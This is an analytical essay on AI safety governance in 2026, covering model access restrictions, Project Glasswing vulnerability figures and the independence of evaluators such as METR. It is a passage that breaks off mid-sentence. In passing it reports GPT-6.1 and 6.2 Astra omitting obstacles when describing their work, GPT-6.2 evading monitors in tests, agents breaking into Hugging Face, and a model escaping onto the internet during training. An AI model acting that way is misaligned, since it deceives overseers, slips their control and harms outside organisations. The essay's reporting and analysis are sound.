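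Project Glasswing did little for these researchers because Anthropic chose partners for the importance of their software, and a small research group had no such software to offer, even with perfect security. Fable 5 was on general sale, but its classifiers blocked some safety work. One researcher had requests refused while working on an unusual language model design and stopped using Fable for such work, partly out of fear that it would secretly give worse answers. Another used it for hours on small models without trouble. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem was, and outsiders couldn't measure it.

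Access also varied between companies. METR said that OpenAI had given it a version of GPT‑5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release. Apollo Research had no version of Fable 5 without the classifier that screens AI research. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get adequate access, including to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. This helps people who are evaluating the model, but not those who want to use it as an assistant in other safety research. The companies' trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity do not solve that problem either.

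A delay of a few months matters more the faster models improve. In a rough projection based on a forecast by the AI Futures group, the newest models in June 2028 would make a laboratory's software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, while a model three months older would make an outsider's research about twice as fast. By May 2029, the laboratory would be working 1,700 times as fast and the outsider 84 times. The later figures are extremely speculative, and most safety research would speed up less than programming. Still, anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development has a strong reason to fear being locked out.

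The accusation may still apply to safety teams inside the companies, which help design the classifiers that block outside researchers. Some people in the wider safety community also want roughly what critics accuse them of wanting. In one discussion of the access gap, a participant welcomed closing off models to the public as a step towards an eventual pause, but agreed that safety organisations should keep their access. Some safety researchers therefore do hold the view the gatekeeping claim attributes to them, but the claim is wrong about their power to act on it, since most of them can't get access even for themselves.

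### What happened to GPT‑6.1 Astra

GPT‑6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a company giving up a finished model over its behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but said in late September that it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Later reports variously described the model as shelved, held back or scrapped, which could leave readers unsure whether it was ever released.

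OpenAI did not release GPT‑6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back. OpenAI did sell two other GPT‑6.1 models, Sol and Terra.

Customers who had expected a new Astra in October therefore waited until the middle of November. It is less clear whether they then got a better-behaved model. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT‑6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT‑6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT‑6.2 was also better at evading the company's monitors in some tests. It may still have been a large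 improvement on GPT‑6.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two without GPT‑6.1's results.

GPT‑6.1 Terra is an even better example of why a high danger rating need not delay a product much. It also met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest rating. Help Net Security reported in late October that OpenAI was offering it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to developers, at half the price of GPT‑5.6 Terra. OpenAI was selling it for jobs such as entering invoices into accounting software less than two months after first giving any model that rating. It kept the protections it had built for Astra.

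### Evidence of delay and evidence of haste

OpenAI's training pauses show that safety problems can slow the company down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it isolated its systems better and expanded monitoring. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. In September, another model got onto the internet during training by exploiting a faulty setting. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that this training had only recently resumed, with the models cut off from the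 internet.

OpenAI now says that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Companies have some reason to exaggerate how careful they are, especially after a scandal, but OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a finished product while competing with Anthropic for business customers, so the delays are hard to dismiss as public relations.

It is harder to tell how much of the delay was due to safety staff. An AI company whose agents break into other firms faces lawsuits and angry customers, so any sensible executive would want to fix the problem before training a stronger model, with or without pressure from safety staff. Their influence is easier to see when they want to stop something that has not yet gone wrong, and their record in those cases is much worse.

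In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling much more capable future AI, both resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that only two of the five technical and security leaders who had joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at its start still held the same or similar roles. Others may have moved for different reasons, but a safety leader with Leike's concerns would have had less need to resign if he could veto releases.

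The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had also cut testing time, giving employees and outside groups only days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT‑4 recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is only a partial answer, because although software can run thousands of standard questions overnight, a skilled tester may still need weeks to discover an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

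Companies have also made their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. In November Anthropic nevertheless postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, though its safety staff could no longer cite a pledge that required it to wait.

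Competition put pressure on companies to make these changes. By Epoch AI's count, the lead at the frontier changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. At that rate, a company that delays its best model by two months can expect a competitor to pass it, which gives it a commercial reason to avoid long delays. The count also suggests that safety work was not delaying new models for long, at least until the summer of 2026.

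The accusation that safety staff delay releases is therefore partly right. Their tests, and the safeguards added as a result, delayed some models in 2026, usually by weeks, as OpenAI admits. But at OpenAI, safety staff advise executives who can overrule them. A government imposed the longest interruption to a model already on sale, Fable 5, and Anthropic's staff could not stop it. OpenAI could help settle what remains uncertain by publishing what its Safety Advisory Group recommended for each launch and whether the executives agreed.

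## Does restricting access reduce harm?

Restricting access to a model reduces harm only if it prevents more damage by attackers than it causes by depriving defenders of the model.

Restricting a model has little effect on people who have a good substitute, whether they would misuse the model or use it well, so better substitutes reduce both the benefits and the drawbacks of restriction. If a cheap public model could do everything Mythos does, restricting Mythos would be pointless but also nearly harmless.

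### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. They surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and disinformation, and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought researchers disagreed so much partly because each study covered different parts of the problem.

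*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sets out a framework with six steps. The last column of the table applies them to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The comparison is between giving the model to chosen partners and offering it to anyone through a paid interface, because Anthropic was not deciding whether to publish the weights.

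| Step | Question | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who would attack whom, and how? | For example, a criminal group that breaks into poorly protected organisations |
| Existing risk | What can the attackers do already? | Find many flaws with public models, but turn fewer of them into working attacks |
| Existing defences | What already stops them? | Software updates, access controls and logging, where organisations use them |
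| Marginal risk | What would general sale add? | Mainly faster and cheaper working attacks |
| Difficulty of defence | How hard is it to counter the addition? | Possible one flaw at a time, but repairs are slow |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | How good the attackers' substitutes are and how soon they get better ones |

Whether restricting access reduces harm depends on who might misuse the model. An intelligence service can often manage without Mythos, and complete beginners may gain less from it than expected. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), results depend heavily on how well people direct the models and check their output.

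In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw detection to be low, based on experience with earlier technology. They expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a newer assessment by some Epoch researchers and a guest. They found it unclear whether Mythos was ahead of the trend at finding flaws, but thought it was a big advance in exploiting them.

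This difference matters because an attacker needs a working attack, while a defender can often find and repair a flaw without one, although an attack helps to prove that the flaw is serious. If Epoch's researchers are right, much of what Mythos added was more useful to attackers. That is a good reason to restrict Mythos, and an even better reason to restrict the writing of attacks while letting more people search for flaws. Anthropic began to do this in August, when it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5.

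GPT‑5.5 soon rivalled Mythos, and Axios reported that third-party tests suggested GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks. However, OpenAI restricted the Cyber version too, so most criminals could not use it as a substitute, and its existence did not make Mythos safer to release.

### What Project Glasswing found and what people repaired

Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. On 22 May, about six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

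Mozilla's result is the most useful of these because it is a count of repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 serious flaws its partners had fixed, or who had judged their severity. But outside evidence supports the claim that companies were finding far more flaws. Epoch AI, which tracks the public catalogue of software flaws, saw a sharp rise in serious ones around the time the partners received Mythos in late March. Other AI tools were also improving, so Mythos may not account for the whole rise.

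Anthropic publishes much more about its own search of open-source software. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) passed on figures showing that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs. The share of reported flaws with a known repair had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those five months, Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 reports a month, and they completed about 100 repairs.

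In May Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. That figure probably covers only finished repairs, which so soon after the launch were bound to be the quick ones. By then maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, that it misses some unannounced repairs, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

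By November, the 90-day window no longer explained much of the backlog. Even if every flaw repaired by then had been reported by 22 May, about 60% of the reports made by that date would have had no known repair more than five months later. Some of the reports were probably false alarms, since Anthropic had sent more than 1,000 without checking them first, often at the maintainers' request. But most of the backlog is more likely due to volunteers having too little time.

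By November, six outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of almost 38,000 suspected flaws and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real, according to Anthropic. This is the closest figure so far to the missing false alarm rate. It probably makes the model look better than it is, because Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious, and the firms count a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

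*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is a more independent check, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Nearly five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. The ledger also contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than repaired ones. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. Garrity also reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos: one security flaw, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

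Five reports to one project are too few to estimate the overall false alarm rate, but the gap in severity ratings is a real problem for Anthropic's headline figures. The maintainers know how people use their software, so they are usually better judges of whether an attacker could do much with a flaw, though an overworked maintainer may underrate a problem.

Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. In the meantime, it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that it hasn't been changed, but until then they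 can't use it to tell whether the flaw is real.

Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source code. Anthropic said its business customers had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, its scanning product. That was more than 20 times the number of known open-source repairs at the time. Claude Security then ran on Opus 4.7, a model outside the restricted programme, so a company that Anthropic had left out of Glasswing could still find and fix many flaws if it could afford the product and had engineers to do the work.

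### Repeating Mythos's discoveries with smaller models

The security company AISLE tested whether much smaller models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how eight models were given the one faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, with some explanation of how it handled network data. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, while Mythos costs $25 for the same amount of input.

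The models did much worse on the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which involves arithmetic that goes wrong with very large numbers. Only one of the eight identified the full chain of errors. Another, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, labelled the OpenBSD code "robust".

After an outsider noticed that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times on each version, faulty and repaired. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only one model was right every time. Fort suspects that the instructions encouraged the models to look for problems. A model that nearly always reports a flaw would do well on the original test but be of little use.

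False alarms matter far more when a model has to search a whole program than when a researcher hands it only the faulty function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and only one has a serious flaw. A model that always spots the flaw but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe functions will produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the one correct warning, and someone has to check them all. Handing the model only the faulty function avoids this problem, but it also removes most of the work of finding the flaw.

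Fort accepts this limit and says the tests do not show that open models can find and exploit a flaw on their own. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, claimed more than AISLE had shown. Fort argues that the software around a model, which selects what to examine and filters out bad answers, matters more than the model itself. AISLE builds such software, so the conclusion suits its business, but it published the full transcripts for others to examine.

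AISLE then tested whether its free tool, nano-analyzer, could find the same FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool found it in repeated tests, using models as small as the cheapest one in the first experiment. It also reports new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence because nobody had already published them.

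An independent test suggests that the method may be less dependable than AISLE's account implies. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the flaw. Even this test gave the models some help, because 50 files is a much smaller search than a whole operating system.

Writing an attack was harder for the small models. Mythos had needed to deliver more code than the FreeBSD flaw would let through at once, so it split the attack across 15 requests. Fort described the size limit to the small models and asked for a solution. None suggested the same one, though several offered alternatives that AISLE did not test. Fort thinks this kind of inventiveness is what sets Mythos apart.

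These experiments weaken the case for restricting access to AI that can find flaws, because a skilled attacker could build a search tool around an open model too. They do much less to weaken the case for restricting access to AI that can write attacks.

### How long the restriction can work

Restricting access to a model stops working well once attackers can download one that is as good. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI compared their general abilities, while AISI tested their hacking skills. Lyptus Research, according to The Decoder, rated hacking tasks by how long they take a person. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of the gap in hacking.

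| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, on average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking tasks, by human working time | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

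The four-month figure is therefore probably too short for hacking. It is also an average, so the wait for any particular model may be longer. Epoch's October estimate concerns GLM‑5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index. People were already using GLM‑5.3 by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. If it was six to seven months behind at its release, it matched closed models from February or earlier, before Mythos existed. So in mid-October, six months after the Mythos announcement, the best open model Epoch had tested was apparently still weaker than Mythos at hacking.

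The two government institutes also found a large gap. CAISI judged GLM‑5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In a joint test by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM‑5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so a user would not have to remove them.

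Attackers may also gain access to the restricted model itself. A small group reportedly began using Mythos Preview without authorisation on the day it was announced, although Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had not used it for cyberattacks.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers exploit it. Open-source developers usually publish a fix in their code before users receive it as an update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM‑5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model therefore does not need Mythos to exploit a flaw that Mythos found if users have not yet installed the fix.

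### What four months could achieve

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they repair flaws. Suppose they know of 1,000 serious flaws when the restriction begins, and attackers get an equally good model four months later. If defenders repair r flaws a month, the share still open by then is 1 − 4r/1,000.

The slow rate in the table is close to the pace of open-source repairs in Anthropic's figures. The other starting numbers are all assumptions, including the share of users who fail to install each repair in time, which is set at a quarter.

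| | Slow repairs | Fast repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws known at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repairs per month | 100 | 200 |
| Repaired after four months | 400 | 800 |
| Still open | 600 (60%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flaws that still expose the average user, counting missed updates | 700 (70%) | 400 (40%) |

Without the restriction, attackers would have had the model on the first day, when all 1,000 flaws were open, so the four-month delay has some benefit even if repairs are slow. At the slow rate, however, defenders would need ten months to repair everything, which is longer than any of the estimated lags. With fast repairs, half of the remaining exposure comes from users who did not install an update, so at that point getting updates installed may help more than writing further repairs.

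The example leaves out new discoveries. At the pace of Anthropic's reports, maintainers would learn of about 2,600 more flaws during the four months. They would need to repair the worst ones first, and Claude's tendency to overrate severity makes those harder to pick out. The new discoveries would not in themselves make the software more dangerous, because the flaws existed before anyone found them.

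The effect of restricting access also depends on what is holding repairs back. Open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so giving Mythos to thousands more bug hunters might have added to their backlog. But a company with its own code and engineers could have started repairs sooner with access to the model, and nobody else was likely to scan its private code for it. The restriction probably harmed open-source projects little and these companies more, though some of them could buy Claude Security instead.

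### The costs that counts of flaws leave out

The test at the start of this section is about harm, but Anthropic's published figures for Glasswing count flaws. Many flaws never lead to an attack, and one serious flaw can do more damage than a thousand minor ones. Estimating the harm that repairs prevented would require knowing how likely attackers were to find each flaw, whether they could have used it, and how much damage would have resulted. The published figures don't provide this information.

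They also leave out the losses of excluded defenders. Hugging Face's trouble with Fable 5 during the July attack shows that such losses can happen. A less skilled victim might have lost much more, or might have gained nothing from Mythos because it had nobody to act on the results. Without knowing how many organisations fall into each group, it is hard to say whether the restriction did more good than harm.

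Anthropic could help to answer this question because it gave organisations access to Mythos in stages. Researchers could compare how often similar organisations suffered break-ins before and after they got access, and how quickly they repaired serious flaws. They would have to allow for Anthropic choosing its first partners for their importance and requiring good security from later ones. Companies often keep break-ins quiet, so insurance claims might be more reliable than public announcements.

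If users move to Chinese open-weight models, it may also be hard to tell whether access restrictions caused the move. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM‑5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic successful, so customers have alternatives, but many may switch simply because these models are cheaper. Usage records from the nearly three weeks in June when nobody could buy Fable 5 might help separate the effect of restrictions from that of price, especially if they show whether customers returned in July.

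A customer who switches does not necessarily cause harm. A small software firm that runs GLM‑5.3 on its own machines may be just as safe as before. The restriction backfires if attackers switch too, because nobody can then monitor them or cut them off. The total number of users who switched would not be enough to work out how many were attackers.

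## Are the outside evaluators independent?

Much of what the public knows about the July attack on Hugging Face comes from METR's investigation. METR could help settle many other disputes about AI companies if people trusted it. But when Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in September 2026 that evaluators such as METR should work inside every frontier company, critics replied that METR was too close to Anthropic to check it. Their reply extended an older charge that a few rich donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay the people who are supposed to give neutral advice about that risk.

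### Donors and advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the fellows might draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and steer it towards licensing rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon denied that it ran the fellowships to promote particular policies.

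Politico documented the payments well, but showing that donors used the fellows to change policy would take evidence of what the fellows did in those offices. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so it often relies on advisers whose salaries somebody else pays.

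The dispute reached the US government's AI institute in March 2024. VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Christiano had helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots, so his qualifications were hard to dispute. The Commerce Department appointed him the institute's head of AI safety in April.

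This episode is also connected to METR through Christiano, because METR began as a team inside his Alignment Research Center. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, came to lead the team and still runs METR, which became independent in 2023.

### METR's money and its donors' shares

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Infobae lists Schmidt Sciences and the Sijbrandij and Packard foundations among METR's funders, along with groups linked to effective altruism. METR refuses money from the AI companies it evaluates and from their employees.

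Two days after Amodei's essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass, posting as kevinnbass (2026), alleged that METR depended on Anthropic's success because METR's donors owned Anthropic shares. He called for a congressional investigation. The post had nearly five million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described it without vouching for its accuracy. Public statements and records support some of his claims better than others.

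| Bass's claim | What others have confirmed or disputed |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a charitable foundation | Moskovitz agrees, and says he gets no personal benefit from them |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic; $7.7 billion is that maximum at a company valuation of $965 billion |
| They are most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation | Its latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic, though it gives private holdings only in broad categories |
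| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | METR says it has never taken payment for assessing a named company |
| The same donors pay for alarming journalism through the Tarbell Center | Tarbell says that Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, supplied most of its money as of 2025, but that donors do not control its reporting |

The claim about Good Ventures' portfolio is doubtful even on Bass's own figures. If the foundation owned Anthropic shares worth $7.7 billion on top of the $10.1 billion in its filing, the shares would make up about 43% of the total. That would be a huge stake in one company, but Good Ventures would still have billions of dollars if Anthropic failed, so Bass is wrong to suggest that METR's supporters could hardly survive without Anthropic.

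It is also unclear how much of this money reaches METR. The essayist SE Gyges describes one possible route in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was part of it, though METR seems to have mostly ended that connection since. But METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits "I can't prove" it.

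If he is right and the $10 million is part of the $71 million, about 14% of METR's new money came by this route. METR could carry on without it, but its other donors with links to effective altruism may also own Anthropic shares. METR could easily ask them and publish the answers. METR's rule against taking money from AI companies' employees has an odd gap if a foundation with a far larger stake in Anthropic can still donate.

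Bass also argues that METR helps Anthropic whatever it finds, because a reassuring report protects the share price and an alarming one advertises how powerful Anthropic's models are. This is a weakness in his theory, since nothing METR publishes could count against it. A more modest and defensible claim is that METR's staff may hesitate to publish something that would badly damage a company in which their donors have invested. Infobae found no proof that METR follows Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a joint plan to capture regulators.

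### Friends, former colleagues and access

METR has disclosed, in a passage that SE Gyges quotes, that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley where some of those companies' employees have desks.

Other connections are less direct. Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several of its prominent employees used to work for Coefficient Giving. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeats a New York Post report that Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei. But neither Karnofsky nor Christiano runs METR, so these connections are better evidence that the field is small than that anyone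 would punish an evaluator for a harsh report.

The Blaze also objects to METR's links with effective altruism, including those Barnes had as a student. Shared beliefs and friendship could bias an evaluation in opposite directions. An evaluator who has expected an AI catastrophe for ten years may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while one whose friends built the model may give them the benefit of the doubt. Critics who accuse METR of both biases need to say which one they think affected a particular report.

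METR's need for access is the hardest tie to remove. It can't study an unreleased model unless the developer lets it, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline the next request. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to get access to OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning, before the June release. METR (2026) stated at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI required any changes.

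The companies also give METR large numbers of free tokens. Gyges considers these payment in kind, worth millions of dollars. "Payment" seems too strong a word for tokens METR uses to test the company's own model, since the company would gain nothing by charging METR to test it. But METR says it uses the donated access and tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so they also support some of its ordinary work. METR could avoid this problem by buying the tokens for that work with its donors' money.

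### What Anthropic set up

Shortly before Amodei's essay, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR into four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic said it was willing to extend the work. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and on 15 October it announced a longer-term arrangement with METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews.

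| Evaluator | What it does at Anthropic | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Six employees assess models, incidents and safety practices | METR's donors, while Anthropic provides laptops, office space and access | Its own assessments without approval, after limited redactions |
| Accenture | Attacks new models to find weaknesses, assesses alignment, tests safeguards | Anthropic | No common standard existed when Anthropic announced the deal |
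| SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Unclear | Results that Anthropic has approved |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic has created three levels of access. SecureBio is at the lowest. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. In October METR was the only evaluator at the top level, where it could see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

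METR's right to publish is a large improvement on the terms OpenAI set in June. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers that something is missing and whether it thinks Anthropic was right to remove it. So if Anthropic removed an embarrassing finding by calling it an architectural detail, METR could at least object publicly.

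The reported terms don't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Gyges had raised this objection a month earlier, when he wrote that METR's staff would know they could be thrown out if they failed to "play nice". A right to publish makes that threat less effective because METR could report its own expulsion, but it would still lose access to Anthropic's next model.

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years. Accenture could therefore lose a large business relationship if Anthropic dislikes its conclusions. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in the announcement, saying that the evaluator's funding should come from a pooled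 fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet.

A pooled fund could charge every frontier developer a fee and let an independent board choose and pay the evaluators. Anthropic could then neither reward Accenture for a favorable report nor save money by dismissing it. A law or binding contract would also be needed, because the fund would not by itself give evaluators the right to enter a developer's building. Even without a fund, Anthropic could have chosen an evaluator that was not one of its biggest customers.

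Six people may also be too few to look for problems thoroughly, even if they are fully independent. Anthropic employs thousands, and METR told journalists that it had only about 35 staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the access but said that just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents would take up most of the team's time.

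### How the rules for financial auditors compare

Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied to it. He writes that auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking. American rules for auditors of listed companies support part of this argument.

Personal relationships matter to an auditor's independence. Regulators ask whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would trust the auditor to be impartial. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle two cases. In one, a partner had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, and in the other, a partner on the audit team had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. Both relationships were between someone doing the audit and an executive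 responsible for the accounts. A METR evaluator with a close friend on the Anthropic team under review would be in a similar position. Christiano's old house share with Amodei is different because Christiano no longer runs the organisation that does the evaluating.

Auditing's rules on money are less strict than Gyges's comparison suggests, because listed companies pay their own auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, American law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and setting the fee. It also bans audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The firm and the staff on the audit may not own the client's shares. METR's refusal of company money goes further than these rules require, while Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would probably disqualify Accenture as the company's auditor. Auditing has no good equivalent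 for donors who own shares in the client, because accounting firms don't depend on donations.

Financial auditors also have rules about taking jobs with clients. Under the American profession's code of ethics, an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client must report it and stop working on that client's audit. If a member of the audit team later becomes the client's finance chief, the firm normally has to wait a year before it can audit the client again. In 2026, a METR evaluator worked on an assessment of Anthropic while in talks about a job there, which the auditors' code would have ruled out.

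The law also gives auditors some protection against dismissal. A listed company can replace its auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days, disclose any recent disagreement over the accounts, and hire another firm, since it still needs an audit. Anthropic could give METR similar protection by promising that, if it ever ends the arrangement, it will publish its reasons and admit another evaluator on the same terms.

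Anthropic prefers to compare the scheme to banking, where government supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks. METR's staff may work in the same building as the people they assess, as bank supervisors do, but they have none of a supervisor's legal powers. Gyges accuses METR of complicity in a lie because it didn't correct Amodei's comparison. That accusation looks unfair, because METR had said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post about its informal tests of GPT‑4 and Claude, that it had not intended to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Still, METR could usefully have repeated the point in September.

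### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluation groups, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific conflicts, such as anyone working on the evaluation also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

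The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in November 2026 for its members' ties to AI companies and their investors. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and concluded it was full of loopholes. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1's clauses with the rules that scientific journals and medical associations use.

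His best objection concerns the question about employment, which covers only jobs that someone holds during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found three cases that AEF-1's question would miss:

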